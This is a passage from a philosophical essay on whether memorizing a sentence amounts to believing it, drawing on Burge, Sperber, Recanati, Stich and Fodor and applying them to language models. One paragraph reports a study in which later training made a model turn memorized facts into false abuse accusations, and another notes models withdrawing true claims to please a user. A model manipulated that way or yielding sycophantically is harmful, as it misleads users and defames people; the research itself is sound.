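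Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body, experiences and history of hearing and saying the word, in a community where "arthritis" also covers various other rheumatoid ailments. There he is correct to use the word for the trouble in his thigh. But he has no beliefs about arthritis, because nobody around him uses the word to mean arthritis alone and it is hard to see how else he could have picked up the notion. The man himself is the same in both cases, so what he believes must depend partly on how the people around him use their words.

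In the actual case, then, the patient has a false belief about arthritis rather than a true belief about a private category that includes ailments of the thigh. His response to the doctor fits this reading, since he thinks she has corrected him. If he had meant something else by the word, he could have told her so and kept his opinion.

Burge was arguing against the assumption that having a belief requires fully understanding its content. The patient understands arthritis only partially, but he understands a good deal. Burge describes him as rational, intelligent and generally competent in English, and apart from his belief about his thigh, nearly everything he thinks about arthritis is ordinary. Sakai notes in *Incomplete Understanding Without Analyticity* that such thought experiments depend on distinguishing incomplete understanding from linguistic error and from non-standard theorizing.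 A man who says "arthritis" when he means "arteritis" has made a linguistic error, and a rheumatologist who argues that the disease can spread beyond the joints has a non-standard theory.

In *Other Bodies*, Burge allows that someone might have no clear idea how things like aluminum, elms and mackerel look, feel, smell or taste, and still have thoughts about them. Even this person presumably knows that aluminum is a metal or that a mackerel is a fish.

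One can object that the patient would deny that arthritis is the same thing as inflammation of the joints, so he must have two notions where the doctor has one, and can't share hers. But that may show only that he thinks about arthritis in a different way. Pierre, for example, has two notions of London, and at least one of them is the notion his French friends have. McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, contends that the arthritis argument falls far short of establishing the conclusions that philosophers on either side have drawn from it. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, few philosophers in the early 21st century denied Burge's general view that thought depends on the thinker's surroundings.

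Even if Burge is entirely right, the pupil with the answer key differs from the patient, because the patient has one wrong idea among many right ones, while the pupil may have only a single sentence. Someone arguing that the pupil believes that sentence would need to show that a speaker can have a belief about a thing while knowing next to nothing about it.

### Lisa and the millions of suns

Children often accept sentences they don't fully understand. In an example from *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs* (Sperber, 1997), a science teacher tells Lisa's class that there are millions of suns in the universe. Lisa trusts the teacher, but she has always taken "Sun" to be the name of one object, and she doesn't know what "a sun" could be. She can guess that suns are like the Sun, but she can tell that the teacher means something more specific.

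In Sperber's account, a mind keeps a store of representations that it freely uses as premises for inferring other things and deciding what to do. He calls these intuitive beliefs. People can also represent other representations, as when Mary believes that Peter believes that the Earth is flat. Mary's mind then contains the idea that the Earth is flat, but only as part of a belief about Peter, so she doesn't use it to plan her travels. Sometimes the surrounding belief gives a reason to accept the idea inside it. Lisa, for example, intuitively believes something like "The teacher, who is to be trusted on such matters, said that there are millions of 'suns' in the universe." In believing this, she also has what Sperber calls a reflective belief, that there are millions of suns.

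People often copy what they are told into the store. Someone who asks a railway employee for the last Sunday train to Oxford may remember the time for months and forget who gave it. In earlier work, Sperber argued that a well-designed mind wouldn't copy half-understood sentences this way, because contradictions could slip in unnoticed. He grants that our minds might be badly designed in this respect, but his 1997 argument doesn't depend on their design. Lisa can't copy the teacher's sentence because she has no concept of a sun to write it with. She can quote the word but can't yet think with it. *Believing Maurice Bloch on doubting, doubting him on believing*, a post on the Cognition and Culture blog, describes a child in much the same position, who first hears of negative numbers from a teacher.

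Sperber does not deny that Lisa believes, in the everyday sense, that there are millions of suns. She will say so and agree when others say so. He adds that she understands something of what she is saying, as she might not if she were repeating a Latin formula, because she is ready to conclude that there are many suns. So even on his generous account, believing a sentence requires a little understanding of it.

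François Recanati replied in 1997 that Sperber had made such cases too special. For Sperber, a half-understood sentence doesn't yet settle on a single proposition, and the attitude people take to it differs in kind from intuitive belief. Recanati thinks that the content is perfectly definite and the attitude is plain belief. What is unusual is how the believer gets hold of the content, which is by deference, relying on someone else's understanding of a word. Recanati (2000), in *Deferential Concepts*, restates this account with a device he calls the deferential operator, written Rₓ( ). It takes a word s and a person or community x, and produces a concept with this property:

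content of Rₓ(s) = the content that s has for x

If the teacher uses "sun" for stars, Lisa's concept R_teacher(sun) also stands for stars. She and the teacher believe the same proposition, although she thinks of stars only as what the teacher calls "suns". Recanati compares this to the difference between "I" and "you". When a doctor tells a woman "You have arthritis" and she tells her husband "I have arthritis", "you" and "I" refer to the same woman in different ways.

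The accounts differ if the teacher is wrong. Suppose the universe contains only a few thousand stars, along with millions of other glowing balls that look much like the Sun but are not stars. Lisa's guess that there are millions of Sun-like things is then true. But on Recanati's account, her belief that there are millions of suns is false, for the same reason the teacher's is. Sperber can agree that the teacher said something false, but if Lisa's representation still has several possible readings, it isn't clear that she has got anything wrong beyond trusting the teacher.

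Recanati also has to answer the philosopher Keith Donnellan, who would describe these beliefs as beliefs about words. In a version of the arthritis case, a woman who has no idea what arthritis is hears the diagnosis and repeats it at home. Donnellan suggests she believes only that she has an ailment called "arthritis". Recanati replies that the word is part of how she thinks of the disease, but not part of what she thinks. If people had called beeches "elms", the description "the tree called an elm" would pick out beeches. A concept of elms must still refer to elms when we consider that possibility, and Recanati holds that a deferential concept does. The woman is worried about her health, so a change in medical vocabulary wouldn't relieve her worry.

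This seems right for Lisa and the woman, but a deferential concept borrows its content, so somebody at the end of the chain must use the word without deferring. Recanati says that if everybody used "elm" deferentially, the word would not stand for any tree. But in Sperber's example, Bob's Sunday school teacher tells him that the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost are one. Bob understands each word, has only the vaguest idea what the whole could mean, and believes it on her authority. If the doctrine is beyond human understanding, no person at the end of the chain understands it either, so deference gives Bob's belief no definite content. Sperber's account allows for such beliefs.

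For a school test, the condition is easy to meet. Somebody understands the fallacies and the tissues, even if the pupil doesn't.

### What a speaker has to do to defer

Belief would be too easy to acquire if deference worked on any expression. If Anna could apply the operator to the whole sentence in her envelope, she would have a concept whose content is whatever that sentence says. She would then believe that blood is a connective tissue before opening the envelope, which is absurd. Deference must have some limit, and the convincing examples suggest one. Lisa, the diner and the woman with the diagnosis each defer for a single word and understand the rest of the sentence. They know what it means for there to be millions of something, to eat something for lunch, or to have an ailment.

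They also treat the word as part of a language that other people speak. Kripke describes a learner who acquires a name by intending to use it with the same reference as the community. Such a learner can say "Cicero is bald" and express what everyone else expresses by it, whatever he associates with Cicero. Burge's patient accepts the doctor's correction because he believes she knows better than he does what "arthritis" applies to, and he changes what he thinks about his thigh accordingly.

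Speakers rarely defer to other people's usage deliberately. Recanati (2004), in *Reply to Frapolli*, distinguishes a pupil who consciously borrows a word from a teacher from an ordinary speaker who doesn't realise that their mastery of a word is imperfect. The pupil believes that Cicero's prose is full of "synecdoches" without quite understanding what those are. The ordinary speaker defers automatically to the community at large. Villanueva Fernández (2006), in *Ascriptions with an Attitude*, makes a similar distinction. The rules of the language in use fix what a speaker's words mean unless the speaker deliberately lets someone else's usage fix it. Whom a speaker defers to can change what they believe. If the teacher wrongly uses "synecdoche" for any long sentence, a pupil who deliberately borrows her word ends up with a belief about long sentences, while a pupil who defers to English speakers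 in general has a belief about synecdoches.

How much understanding is required also varies from word to word. Hilary Putnam, who could not tell an elm from a beech, pointed out that English speakers accept this but expect people to be able to tell tigers from leopards. On this view, Recanati can say that a purely deferential grasp is enough to count as understanding "elm" but not "tiger".

Cappelen and Deutsch think even these requirements are too strict. In *Reference Without Deference*, they argue that speakers can share content without deferring to experts or to their community at all. If they are right, the pupil's words can mean the same as the examiner's even if the pupil cares little about correct usage. That would still leave open whether he believes what his sentence says.

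Suppose a pupil who has memorized the sentence about the appeal to ignorance also knows what it is to treat a lack of evidence as proof, takes "appeal to ignorance" to be the logicians' name for some mistake, trusts the source and would accept correction. On Recanati's account, he believes what the teacher believes. On Sperber's, he has a reflective belief. On both accounts, he believes more than a claim about a string of words.

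### Whether a language model can defer

Models learn nearly all their words from other people's texts, so if they can defer to others at all, they should be able to do so almost everywhere. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) makes the best case for a first step in this direction, which is that a model's words can refer to things in the world.

"Do Language Models' Words Refer?" compares two ways in which someone at a picnic might come across the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In one, ants crawling through the sand happen to trace its letters. In the other, Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends it in a text message. The ants' trail doesn't mean anything, but Luke's message makes a false claim, because Kurt Gödel proved the incompleteness theorem. The comparison is useful for memorized answers because Luke knows so little. All he has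 learned about Giuseppe Peano is one mistaken sentence from a very short article. He still says something about Peano, even though he couldn't tell Peano from Gödel and the only description he could give fits Gödel.

The usual reason for putting models with the ants is that they have only ever received strings of symbols, and the form of a string doesn't determine what it stands for. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the strings in a training text aren't bare forms. People wrote them, using "Peano" in a practice that goes back to Peano himself. Luke has no access to that history either, beyond having read a sentence that belongs to it. On this view the history fixes the reference whether or not the speaker knows anything about it. (Whether any mere copy of a text inherits its meaning in this way is a further question.)

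The next question is whether a model belongs to the linguistic community, as Luke does and the ants don't. Mandelkern and Linzen consider two requirements that might exclude it. The first is drawing the inferences that other speakers draw, for example from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". They see no obstacle in principle, because models learn connections between words best. The second is having the right intentions. Requiring speakers to intend a word to refer to whatever fits their main beliefs would be too strict, since Luke's main belief about Peano fits Gödel. Requiring explicit thoughts about reference would also be too strict, since small children don't have them. The remaining candidate is an implicit intention to use the word as one's community does. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models have this intention, and warn against holding them to a higher standard than children.

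They add the case of Izzy, who is raised from birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and interacts with the world only through text on a screen. If he learned to write "Get me out of here!" and to chat about Peano, few people would deny that his words referred to things outside the chamber. So isolation from the world is not enough to stop words from referring to things in it. But the example can't show that a model is like Izzy in the other relevant ways. Izzy is a human being who wants to get out, and that alone makes it natural to credit him with intentions.

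Mandelkern and Linzen report that Gary Ostertag denies that models intend to refer in line with a community. One might hold that such an intention requires consciousness, goals of one's own or some representation of oneself. Patrick Butlin accepts the appeal to a word's history for chatbots but not for language models as such. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald think that models are not members of our speech communities, but that their words still refer because their output is causally sensitive to whether their data are intelligible.

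Accepting correction doesn't settle the matter either. Training corrects a model in a sense, by bringing its usage into line with the community's, but Burge's patient accepts his doctor's word because he thinks she knows. In conversation, a model may withdraw a claim when a user objects. If it would withdraw a true claim just as readily, it is yielding to whoever spoke last rather than deferring to people who understand the word better. A model that resisted ignorant objections and yielded to informed ones would look much more like Burge's patient.

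Mandelkern and Linzen argue only that a model's words may refer, and set aside whether the model itself refers to anything by using them. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that the model believes what it writes. Luke's text message expresses a belief because Luke read the article, took it to be true and wrote to pass it on. The history of the word "Peano" explains why his belief is about Peano. It doesn't explain why he has a belief at all, and we want to know whether the model has one.

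### Why a letter is harder to rescue

Deference supplies the missing part of a thought that the speaker otherwise understands. Suppose a pupil memorizes "Muscle is not a connective tissue" and knows what muscle is but has never heard of connective tissue. He can rely on anatomists for the meaning of the unfamiliar term. A pupil who memorizes only that the answer to this question is "B" has no partial thought to complete. If he defers, he must defer for the entire proposition, as Anna would with the sealed envelope.

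One might still try to treat "B" as a borrowed word, which the pupil uses for whatever the examiner uses it for. In Recanati's terms, this would be deference to a local and variable target, where the speaker may not know what content he is expressing. But if the printer reshuffled the options, the target would change, and a pupil who kept writing "B" would have exchanged one belief about anatomy for another without learning or forgetting anything. In Burge's thought experiment, the patient's beliefs also vary with other people's usage, but only when a whole community uses the word differently.

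The pupil also has no experts on "B" to defer to. Anatomists can tell him what connective tissue is, and he can then see that he had been misapplying the term. If someone tells him that the answer is C, he learns that he gave the wrong letter, not that he had misunderstood the letter he gave.

A numeral is an intermediate case, because the pupil knows what seven is. If he remembers that there are seven whole numbers n greater than 1 for which 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, he can understand the counting and rely on his mathematics teacher for the meaning of "perfect nth power". If he remembers only that "7" goes with that question, he doesn't know what there are seven of.

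What a model retained from a leaked item therefore matters. If it kept the whole sentence, it has words with a history of public use in a meaningful structure, and deference could in principle give them a meaning the model doesn't grasp. Even then, the output would express a belief only if that belief helped explain it. Lisa's belief that there are millions of suns helps explain why she repeats the sentence at home, why she concludes that there are many suns, and why she might ask her teacher whether they are all hot. If a model produces the same sentence only as a memorized answer, deference can explain what the sentence means but not why the model produced it.

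## A remembered sentence cut off from other beliefs

Lisa and Burge's patient have many ordinary beliefs connected to the word each only half understands, whereas a memorized answer may be connected to no other beliefs. Stich (1983), in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, describes a woman who could still state one historical fact after forgetting nearly everything that gave it significance.

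### Mrs. T

Mrs. T worked for the family of the philosopher Stephen Stich when he was a child. She had followed politics closely as a young woman, and the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 shocked her deeply. In her sixties she often told the story and explained how the killing had changed the politics of the day. In her seventies her memory began to fail, though her reasoning seemed as sharp as ever. At first she forgot recent things, such as who had won a Senate race or where she had left her knitting. Later she couldn't say how the Senate differed from the House or how long a president's term lasted. Eventually she no longer knew what a president did or who George Washington was.

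Stich gives the gist of a conversation from some weeks before her death. When he asked what had happened to McKinley, she said that he was assassinated. She didn't know where McKinley was now. When Stich asked whether he was alive or dead, she asked "Who?" and then said that she didn't remember. She couldn't say what an assassination was, or whether an assassinated person dies. She had forgotten what dying was and couldn't tell Stich whether she had died herself. But when he asked if she remembered what had happened to McKinley, she said yes, he was assassinated.

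Stich asked many people whether Mrs. T believed, at that point, that McKinley was assassinated, and nearly all said she clearly did not. It seems impossible to believe that someone was assassinated without some idea of what an assassination is and how being dead differs from being alive.

Mrs. T resembles the bare reproducer more than the pupil with the stolen key does, because the pupil has beliefs about which answer the examiners will accept and she doesn't seem to have had even those. Her "Who?" suggests that McKinley's name meant little to her outside the one question that prompted the answer. Yet she spoke sincerely and wasn't copying, and for most of her life she had used the word "assassinated" as other English speakers do. If Kripke's disquotational principle doesn't imply that she had the belief, that must be because she no longer used this word as a normal speaker would.

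### What Stich argued from the case

Stich argues against a theory that beliefs are sentences stored in the brain, which he asks readers to picture as written on a tiny screen in the head. In the version he attacks, the narrow causal version, a stored sentence counts as the belief that p because of its causal potential, meaning the ways it would interact with other stored sentences, with perception and with behaviour. It doesn't matter which of these interactions have actually happened. Stich's own "All men are mortal" once combined with "Socrates was a man" to produce "Socrates was mortal". Otto's "All men are mortal" has never done this, because he has never heard of Socrates. On this theory, he and Stich still have the same belief, because Otto's sentence would produce the same conclusion if he acquired the missing one.

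Suppose that Mrs. T's illness only erased sentences from her screen and left her reasoning and the remaining sentences unchanged.

1. On the narrow causal theory, anyone who has a stored sentence with the causal potential of the belief that McKinley was assassinated has that belief.
2. Mrs. T's sentence has kept this potential. If someone restocked her screen with everything she had lost, the sentence would interact with the rest just as it did in her prime.
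3. So on the narrow causal theory, she still believes that McKinley was assassinated.
4. By the ordinary notion of belief, she does not.
5. So the narrow causal theory does not describe the ordinary notion. What a person believes, in the ordinary sense, depends partly on which other beliefs that person actually has.

The second premise is a stipulation. Stich calls it speculation and says neurologists are far from understanding what happens in such brains. The real Mrs. T's sentence might have decayed into a verbal habit with no potential left. We can set this possibility aside in a thought experiment, but then the fourth premise has to be a judgment about an idealized woman whose sentence is intact. People who hear the story may well be judging the ill woman in the dialogue instead.

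Stich is cautious about the fourth premise too. He notes that intuitions about what someone believes shift with how the question is asked, and that he would be very uncomfortable resting his case on them alone. A relative might say, without sounding absurd, that Mrs. T had forgotten everything about McKinley except that he was assassinated, which suggests that she still believed it. But people who talk this way may mean only that she still remembered the words.

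Even if both premises hold, they do not establish Stich's explanation. Mrs. T lost many beliefs, but she also lost her understanding of the words "assassination" and "death". If understanding those words consists of having certain beliefs, then his explanation is the same as one based on her lost understanding. If it is something else, such as an ability to recognise cases, the missing beliefs may be only a symptom of that loss.

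In his next chapter, *A Content Theory of Belief*, Stich proposes that to report a belief is to compare it with one's own. Someone who says "Mrs. T believes that McKinley was assassinated" is saying that she is in a state with the same content as the one that would underlie the speaker's own sincere "McKinley was assassinated". The comparison fails because the speaker's state belongs to a network of beliefs about killing, death and presidents, and hers does not. On the screen picture, her stored sentence produced her answer in the way that beliefs typically produce sincere assertions, but she lacked the belief that such a sentence normally amounts to. Her case therefore bears on the second premise of the argument from memorization, that believing p requires grasping p, and does not affect the causal condition on expression.

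### Paul and the child who says E = mc²

Stich also imagines a man who, unlike Mrs. T, never understood his sentence. In this example, our descendants have developed a new science with new technical terms, and one of its deep principles is "Hydrogen atoms are single-petaled superheterodyning negentropy flowers." By accident, this one sentence appears on the mental screen of Paul, who is alive today. It has the same causal potential as the scientists' sentence, since it would interact with the rest of their theory if Paul had the rest. As things are, it only leads him to say the words now and then. On the narrow causal theory, he and the scientists share a belief. Stich thinks that, by ordinary standards, Paul's sentence hardly counts as a belief.

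A more familiar case is E = mc². Stich supposes that most literate Americans over the age of seven will affirm it. When his eight-year-old son did, Stich was strongly inclined to think that the boy's belief was radically different from the one he would express with the same words if he stayed interested in science for another decade or two. His belief might change in this way just because he acquired related beliefs, even if the stored sentence stayed the same.

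In Stich's view, Mrs. T doesn't believe what her sentence says, Paul barely has a belief, and the child has one, though not the physicist's. Deference could connect the child's belief with those of a living community of people who understand the formula, but Paul has nobody to defer to because the scientists haven't been born yet.

Stich found a milder form of the same effect when the surrounding beliefs partly overlap. Suppose the future scientists say that the German airship Hindenburg exploded because it was filled with hydrogen. They share most people's opinion about the accident but have very different beliefs about hydrogen. Stich asked people whether these scientists have the same belief about the Hindenburg as a present-day speaker who uses the same words. Most of those with no philosophical theory to defend felt that the answer was yes and no.

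Philosophers often asked Stich what the child or Mrs. T does believe, if not what the words say. He thinks the question makes no sense until someone defines "content". People describe one another's beliefs with their own sentences, and sometimes none fits. The future scientists certainly have beliefs about hydrogen that nobody can now put into English. If that is right, showing that a speaker doesn't believe what the words say leaves open whether they express some other belief that is hard to describe.

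### Which beliefs, and how many

Anyone who holds that a belief depends on surrounding beliefs has to say which ones. Jerry Fodor raised this difficulty in *Psychosemantics* (1987), a defence of the idea that a science of the mind could be built on everyday talk of beliefs and desires. He was attacking meaning holism, which he defined as the view that the content of a belief depends on everything the believer takes to bear on its truth. In his example, which concerns the opera singers Callas and Tebaldi, two people both say that Callas was better, but only one of them counts the opinion of Robert J. Lurtsema as evidence. If meaning holism is true, they have different beliefs about Callas. Hardly any two people would then share a belief, and a psychological law about everyone who believes that p would apply to one person at most.

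Senor (1992), in *Two-factor theories, meaning holism, and intentionalistic psychology*, sets out the three steps that Fodor found in every argument for holism:

1. At least some of the things a believer takes to bear on a belief help to determine its content.
2. There is no principled way of saying which of them do, so either all of them do or none does.
3. Therefore, all of them do.

Fodor thought that anyone who accepted the first step would end up accepting the third. He therefore challenged the reasons for accepting the first step and found them inconclusive. If that step is false, Mrs. T's sentence could still mean that McKinley was assassinated, even after she had lost all her related beliefs.

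That would let Mrs. T's sentence keep its content, but it wouldn't show that she believed it. The sentence "McKinley was assassinated" also keeps its content on a page of an old diary. It is hard to see how Mrs. T took the sentence to be true when she couldn't use it to answer whether McKinley was dead. Fodor's reply is therefore a stronger objection to Stich's explanation of the case than to his verdict that she lacked the belief.

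Fodor's second step is also doubtful because, as Senor points out, there may be a principled way to pick out the beliefs that matter. Holism of Fodor's kind is also an extreme view. Ludwig (1993), in *Is Content Holism Incoherent?*, defines a version on which the content of each of a person's thoughts depends on all the others. On this version, two people who share one thought must share them all, and anyone who learns something new loses every old belief. Ludwig argues that this view contradicts itself and doubts that anyone has ever seriously held it. Mrs. T's case supports at most molecularism, which Ludwig contrasts with holism and which holds that having one thought requires having some others from a related group.

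Stich himself rejected the extreme view. In *Staving Off Catastrophe*, Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991) call Fodor's holist a straw man. On their account, two people share a belief if the beliefs surrounding it are similar enough, so the two opera lovers agree about Callas.

Fodor had considered making sameness of belief a matter of degree, but dismissed this as the sort of "yucky" solution that people in artificial intelligence like. He argued that a scale needs a top, and that nobody can say whether the ideal believer in Callas's superiority trusts Lurtsema or not. Jones and colleagues reply that this choice arises only if every difference counts. They compare belief with being an echidna. An echidna's ancestors are less like echidnas the further back one traces them, and there is no point at which the first echidna appears, but biologists still find the category useful.

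"Partly believing" that p can mean being unsure, as when someone thinks it will probably rain. It can also mean being in a state that only partly resembles the belief that p, however confident one is. The second sense fits Mrs. T, who was not unsure and answered "Oh, yes." A measure of confidence would not capture the way in which her belief was partial.

Her decline shows how the scale might work. When she forgot who had won the latest Senate race, she still believed that McKinley was assassinated. She probably still believed it when she forgot how long presidents serve. By the end she didn't, though the belief need not have disappeared on a particular day. But the number of surviving beliefs seems to matter less than what they are about. If she had kept a hundred memories of McKinley's clothes and speeches but no longer knew that assassinated people are dead, she would not know what had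 happened to him. Most people would say she believed he was assassinated if she had forgotten the rest of American history but knew that somebody called McKinley had been murdered and was therefore dead.

Other gaps make little difference. Stich observes that if a sighted person and a blind person are both told that there is a cat in the next room, and both accept it, people normally say that the two now believe the same thing. People would say this even of Helen Keller, who could neither see nor hear and would have had to check the claim in very different ways. They become less sure when the conversation turns to what the blind person can't see. Someone who can't recognise a cat by sight can still act on the belief in many ways, such as by shutting the door or putting out food, whereas Mrs. T could only repeat hers.

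### Testing Stich's intuitions

In *Empirical Evidence Regarding the Folk Psychological Concept of Belief*, Hewson presented another of Stich's stories to 150 people, most of whom responded to an appeal by email. Tom, who lives in our time, knows a few facts about President Eisenhower, but only under the nickname "Ike". Dick, a young man in Victorian England, knows matching facts about Reginald Angell-James, whom everybody also called "Ike". Both men say, "He was some kind of politician who played golf a lot." Stich reported that most people he asked thought at first that Tom and Dick were expressing different beliefs, because they were talking about different men. This is a broad notion of belief, which takes account of things outside the believer's head. A narrow notion counts only what is inside, so the two beliefs are the same.

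Hewson added a version that stressed the similarities between the two Ikes, and a pair of stories about twins named Sam and Jim. In both stories, two women each look out of a window and think, "There goes Sam", but one of them is looking at Jim. In one story, both women have known Sam for years. In the other, the woman who sees Sam has never met him and takes him for Jim, whom she knows by the name "Sam". Some participants had to say whether the beliefs were the same, and others whether they were the same for the purpose of predicting behaviour. The table gives the percentages who answered "same" or "different", or gave no clear answer.

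| Story | Plain question | Question about predicting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Two Ikes, differences stressed (Stich's version) | 40 / 37 / 23 | 39 / 26 / 35 |
| Two Ikes, similarities stressed | 41 / 22 / 37 | 60 / 10 / 30 |
| Twins, both women have known Sam | 69 / 14 / 17 | 67 / 11 / 22 |
| Twins, only one woman has known Sam | 44 / 40 / 16 | 34 / 32 / 34 |

People split almost evenly on Stich's own story. "Same" was clearly the most common answer in three of the eight conditions, and "different" in none. Hewson concludes that the everyday notion of belief is narrower than Stich claimed.

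That conclusion depends heavily on the twins. Two of the three clear results come from the version in which both women know Sam. In that version, it is natural to say that both believe something about Sam, one of them falsely. If so, the beliefs are about the same man, and a person with a broad notion would also call them the same. Hewson tentatively offers a similar explanation, that a belief can be about Sam only if he has prompted earlier beliefs in the believer. The third clear result, for the two similar Ikes, is better evidence for a narrow notion.

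None of this tests the case of Mrs. T. Stich designed the Ike story so that the two men's surrounding beliefs match exactly and only the person they are talking about differs, and he says it is quite distinct from the cases about surrounding beliefs. The experiment does show that his informal reports of what people say can be wrong, which is a reason for some caution about the near-unanimous verdict he reports on Mrs. T. But the explanations Hewson's participants wrote support Stich's diagnosis of her case. Many who called Tom's and Dick's beliefs different said that a Victorian and a modern man would have different ideas about golf. A substantial number said they couldn't tell whether the beliefs were the same without knowing more about what else each man believed.

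### Memorizing first and learning the meaning later

In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) made language models memorize meaningless strings and then gave the strings a meaning. This is nearly the reverse of what happened to Mrs. T.

The researchers had GPT-4 invent 100 pairs of names for each of five relations, such as a book and its author or a person and that person's mother. Because the pairs were invented, they could not have been in the models' earlier training data. In the first phase, the researchers trained a model on each pair joined by a meaningless token, as in "Gene Finley X Cody Ross", using the same token for every pair with the same relation. The main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is small by current standards, was trained on the list 20 times. In the second phase, they trained it on ordinary questions about some of the pairs, such as "Who is Gene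 Finley's mother?", and then tested it on questions about the others.

After the first phase, the model gave the right name a high probability when it saw "Gene Finley X", but near zero when it saw only "Gene Finley". Its average accuracy on meaningful prompts was 0.36. The researchers then trained it for one pass on 50 pairs per relation, using one wording of the question. Its accuracy on the held-out facts rose to 0.76.

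This measure of accuracy is lenient because it counts an answer as correct if the right name appears anywhere in the next 50 tokens. The probability the model assigned to the right name is a stricter measure. For the held-back facts, it rose from 0.18 to 0.79 when the question used the training wording. When the researchers reworded the question, the probability across all the facts rose only from 0 to 0.17.

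A single example in the second phase could be enough for the model to answer questions in new wordings. In a further test with 100 invented facts about authors, Wu and colleagues used one pair and one question in that phase and repeated them eight times. The model then answered all the facts correctly in the trained wording and 76 percent of the time in other wordings. More thorough memorization helped: when they used 50 pairs in the second phase, accuracy on new wordings was 35 percent after three passes of rote learning and 98 percent after twenty. With more varied English questions in the second phase, the model could also answer in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese.

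Earlier research had suggested that models gain little usable knowledge from rote learning. In 2023, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li reported that a model can store a fact from its training text and still fail to produce it when a question calls for it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues likewise found that models learned least from bare lists of facts. The way a fact is stored may partly explain these results. When Wu and colleagues left out the shared token and had the model memorize only the paired names, the second phase of training no longer worked. That phase seems to have worked by attaching a meaning to the token.

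After the first phase, the model should not be said to believe that Cody Ross is Gene Finley's mother, because nothing it had learned about the two names made them mother and child. "Gene Finley X Cody Ross" was not yet true or false, since different questions in the second phase could have made X mean "took piano lessons from". Wu and colleagues show something similar in a test of possible misuse, where later training led a model to use the same stored pairs for a second, very different claim. The model first memorized 100 facts about who was whose mother. After training on 50 statements that recast the relation as abuse, it made the same accusation about the other 50 pairs, while still answering the original question correctly.

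On the other hand, the second phase can't have taught the model who goes with whom in the pairs it left out, so that information must have come from the rote learning. Measurements of the model's internal activity also suggest that the second phase mainly gave X a meaning. The similarity between prompts ending in X and reworded questions about the same relation rose from 0.58 to 0.71, where 1 means pointing in exactly the same direction, while their similarity to unrelated questions stayed at 0.50. So the model had useful material for a belief, much as Paul does. If a time traveller taught Paul the physics of the future, he could start using his sentence at once and might then believe it, but that wouldn't mean he had believed it all along.

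Restocking Mrs. T's screen, as Stich imagines, would leave her sentence about McKinley unchanged, so its behaviour afterwards would show what potential it had before. The experiment's second phase of training, however, changes the model's weights, which also store the memorized pairs. Success after that training therefore can't show that the pairs were usable before it. A closer analogue would leave the weights unchanged and explain in the prompt that X means "has as mother". If the model could then say who Gene Finley's mother was, the stored pair would have had the potential already.

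Mrs. T and the model also lack different things. She had kept a meaningful English sentence but lost the beliefs that should surround it. Qwen2.5-1.5B had already been trained on a great deal of text about mothers, but its new string had no connection with anything it had learned from that text. On the narrow causal theory, Mrs. T has a belief, but even that theory gives little reason to think the model had one after the first phase. More sentences about mothers would not have changed this, since X had no tendency to combine with them.

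After the second phase, the case for belief is stronger, because the model can use what it memorized under new wordings and in other languages. But it still usually failed to draw conclusions from the memorized facts, even though it could draw them when the same facts were in the prompt. Wu and colleagues trained the model to answer some of the questions in reverse, naming the child when given the mother. Its accuracy on reversed questions about the remaining pairs rose from 0 to only 26 percent. They also tested whether it could combine two stored facts, for example that A is B's mother and that B studied at C, to say where A's child had studied. Without rote learning, it succeeded 14 percent of the time. Five, ten or fifteen passes of rote learning made no difference, and twenty raised the figure to 36 percent. With the relevant facts in the prompt, the model answered every reversed question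 and 95 percent of the two-step ones correctly.

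## What having the concepts requires

The model that learned invented mothers by rote had some grasp of the concept of a mother, but it made little use of it when recalling the pairs. A speaker can therefore have the concepts that make up a proposition without drawing on them in a given answer. The pupil who takes a logic course and then writes "A" because he remembers the stolen answer key has the concept of an appeal to ignorance, but he would have written the same letter without it.

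The argument from memorization depends on the claim that nobody can believe a proposition without grasping it. Philosophers have looked for this grasp mainly in the inferences a speaker can draw, the ability to combine familiar concepts into new thoughts, and how the speaker's understanding is organized.

### Knowing what follows

The American philosopher Robert Brandom imagines a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. It may be as reliable as a person at picking out red things, but it doesn't know that they are coloured or that they aren't green, and it wouldn't treat "That's scarlet" as a reason to say "That's red". Brandom argues in *Making It Explicit* (1994) that having a concept means mastering such connections. Someone who has the concept knows, at least in practice, what a claim commits them to, what would justify it and what it rules out. The parrot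 knows none of this, so its squawk doesn't describe anything as red.

The key memorizer is further from having the concepts than the parrot is. The parrot's squawk depends on colour, whereas the memorizer's "B" depends on the wording of a question and would be the same whatever muscle was made of. A pupil who has memorized the sentence "Muscle is not a connective tissue" does a little better, because he can infer that some part of the body isn't connective tissue and that anyone who says muscle is one is wrong. Brandom's account doesn't specify how many such inferences are enough.

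Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that language models learn the roles of concepts from text, which is full of evidence about what follows from what. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, think it is unclear whether statistical associations amount to inferential roles or only simulate them. A person who calls a tomato red and then denies that it is coloured has made a mistake, and other people can hold him responsible for it. An association between "red" and "coloured" can be strong or weak, but it is harder to say what would make it mistaken.

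### Experts who refuse to infer

Timothy Williamson argues in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007) that someone can have a concept while rejecting even the simplest inferences thought to be essential to it. He describes two native English speakers who won't assent to "Every vixen is a vixen". Peter thinks that a sentence beginning "Every vixen" implies that there are vixens, and a conspiracy theory has convinced him that there are none. Stephen has a theory of vagueness on which borderline vixens keep the sentence from being true. Both learned English in the ordinary way, and in daily life they use "every" as other people do. They may be wrong, but not because they don't know what the words mean.

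Williamson can also point to a real expert, the logician Vann McGee. In 1985 McGee published an apparent counterexample to modus ponens, the rule that leads from "p" and "if p, then q" to "q". Before the American presidential election of 1980, polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, far behind in third place. It seemed right that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican won, then if it wasn't Reagan it would be Anderson. But it seemed wrong that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would, because Carter was running second. McGee may have drawn the wrong conclusion, but it would be silly to say he didn't understand "if".

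This is a serious objection to any list of required inferences. It leaves a weaker requirement standing, because these two claims are different:

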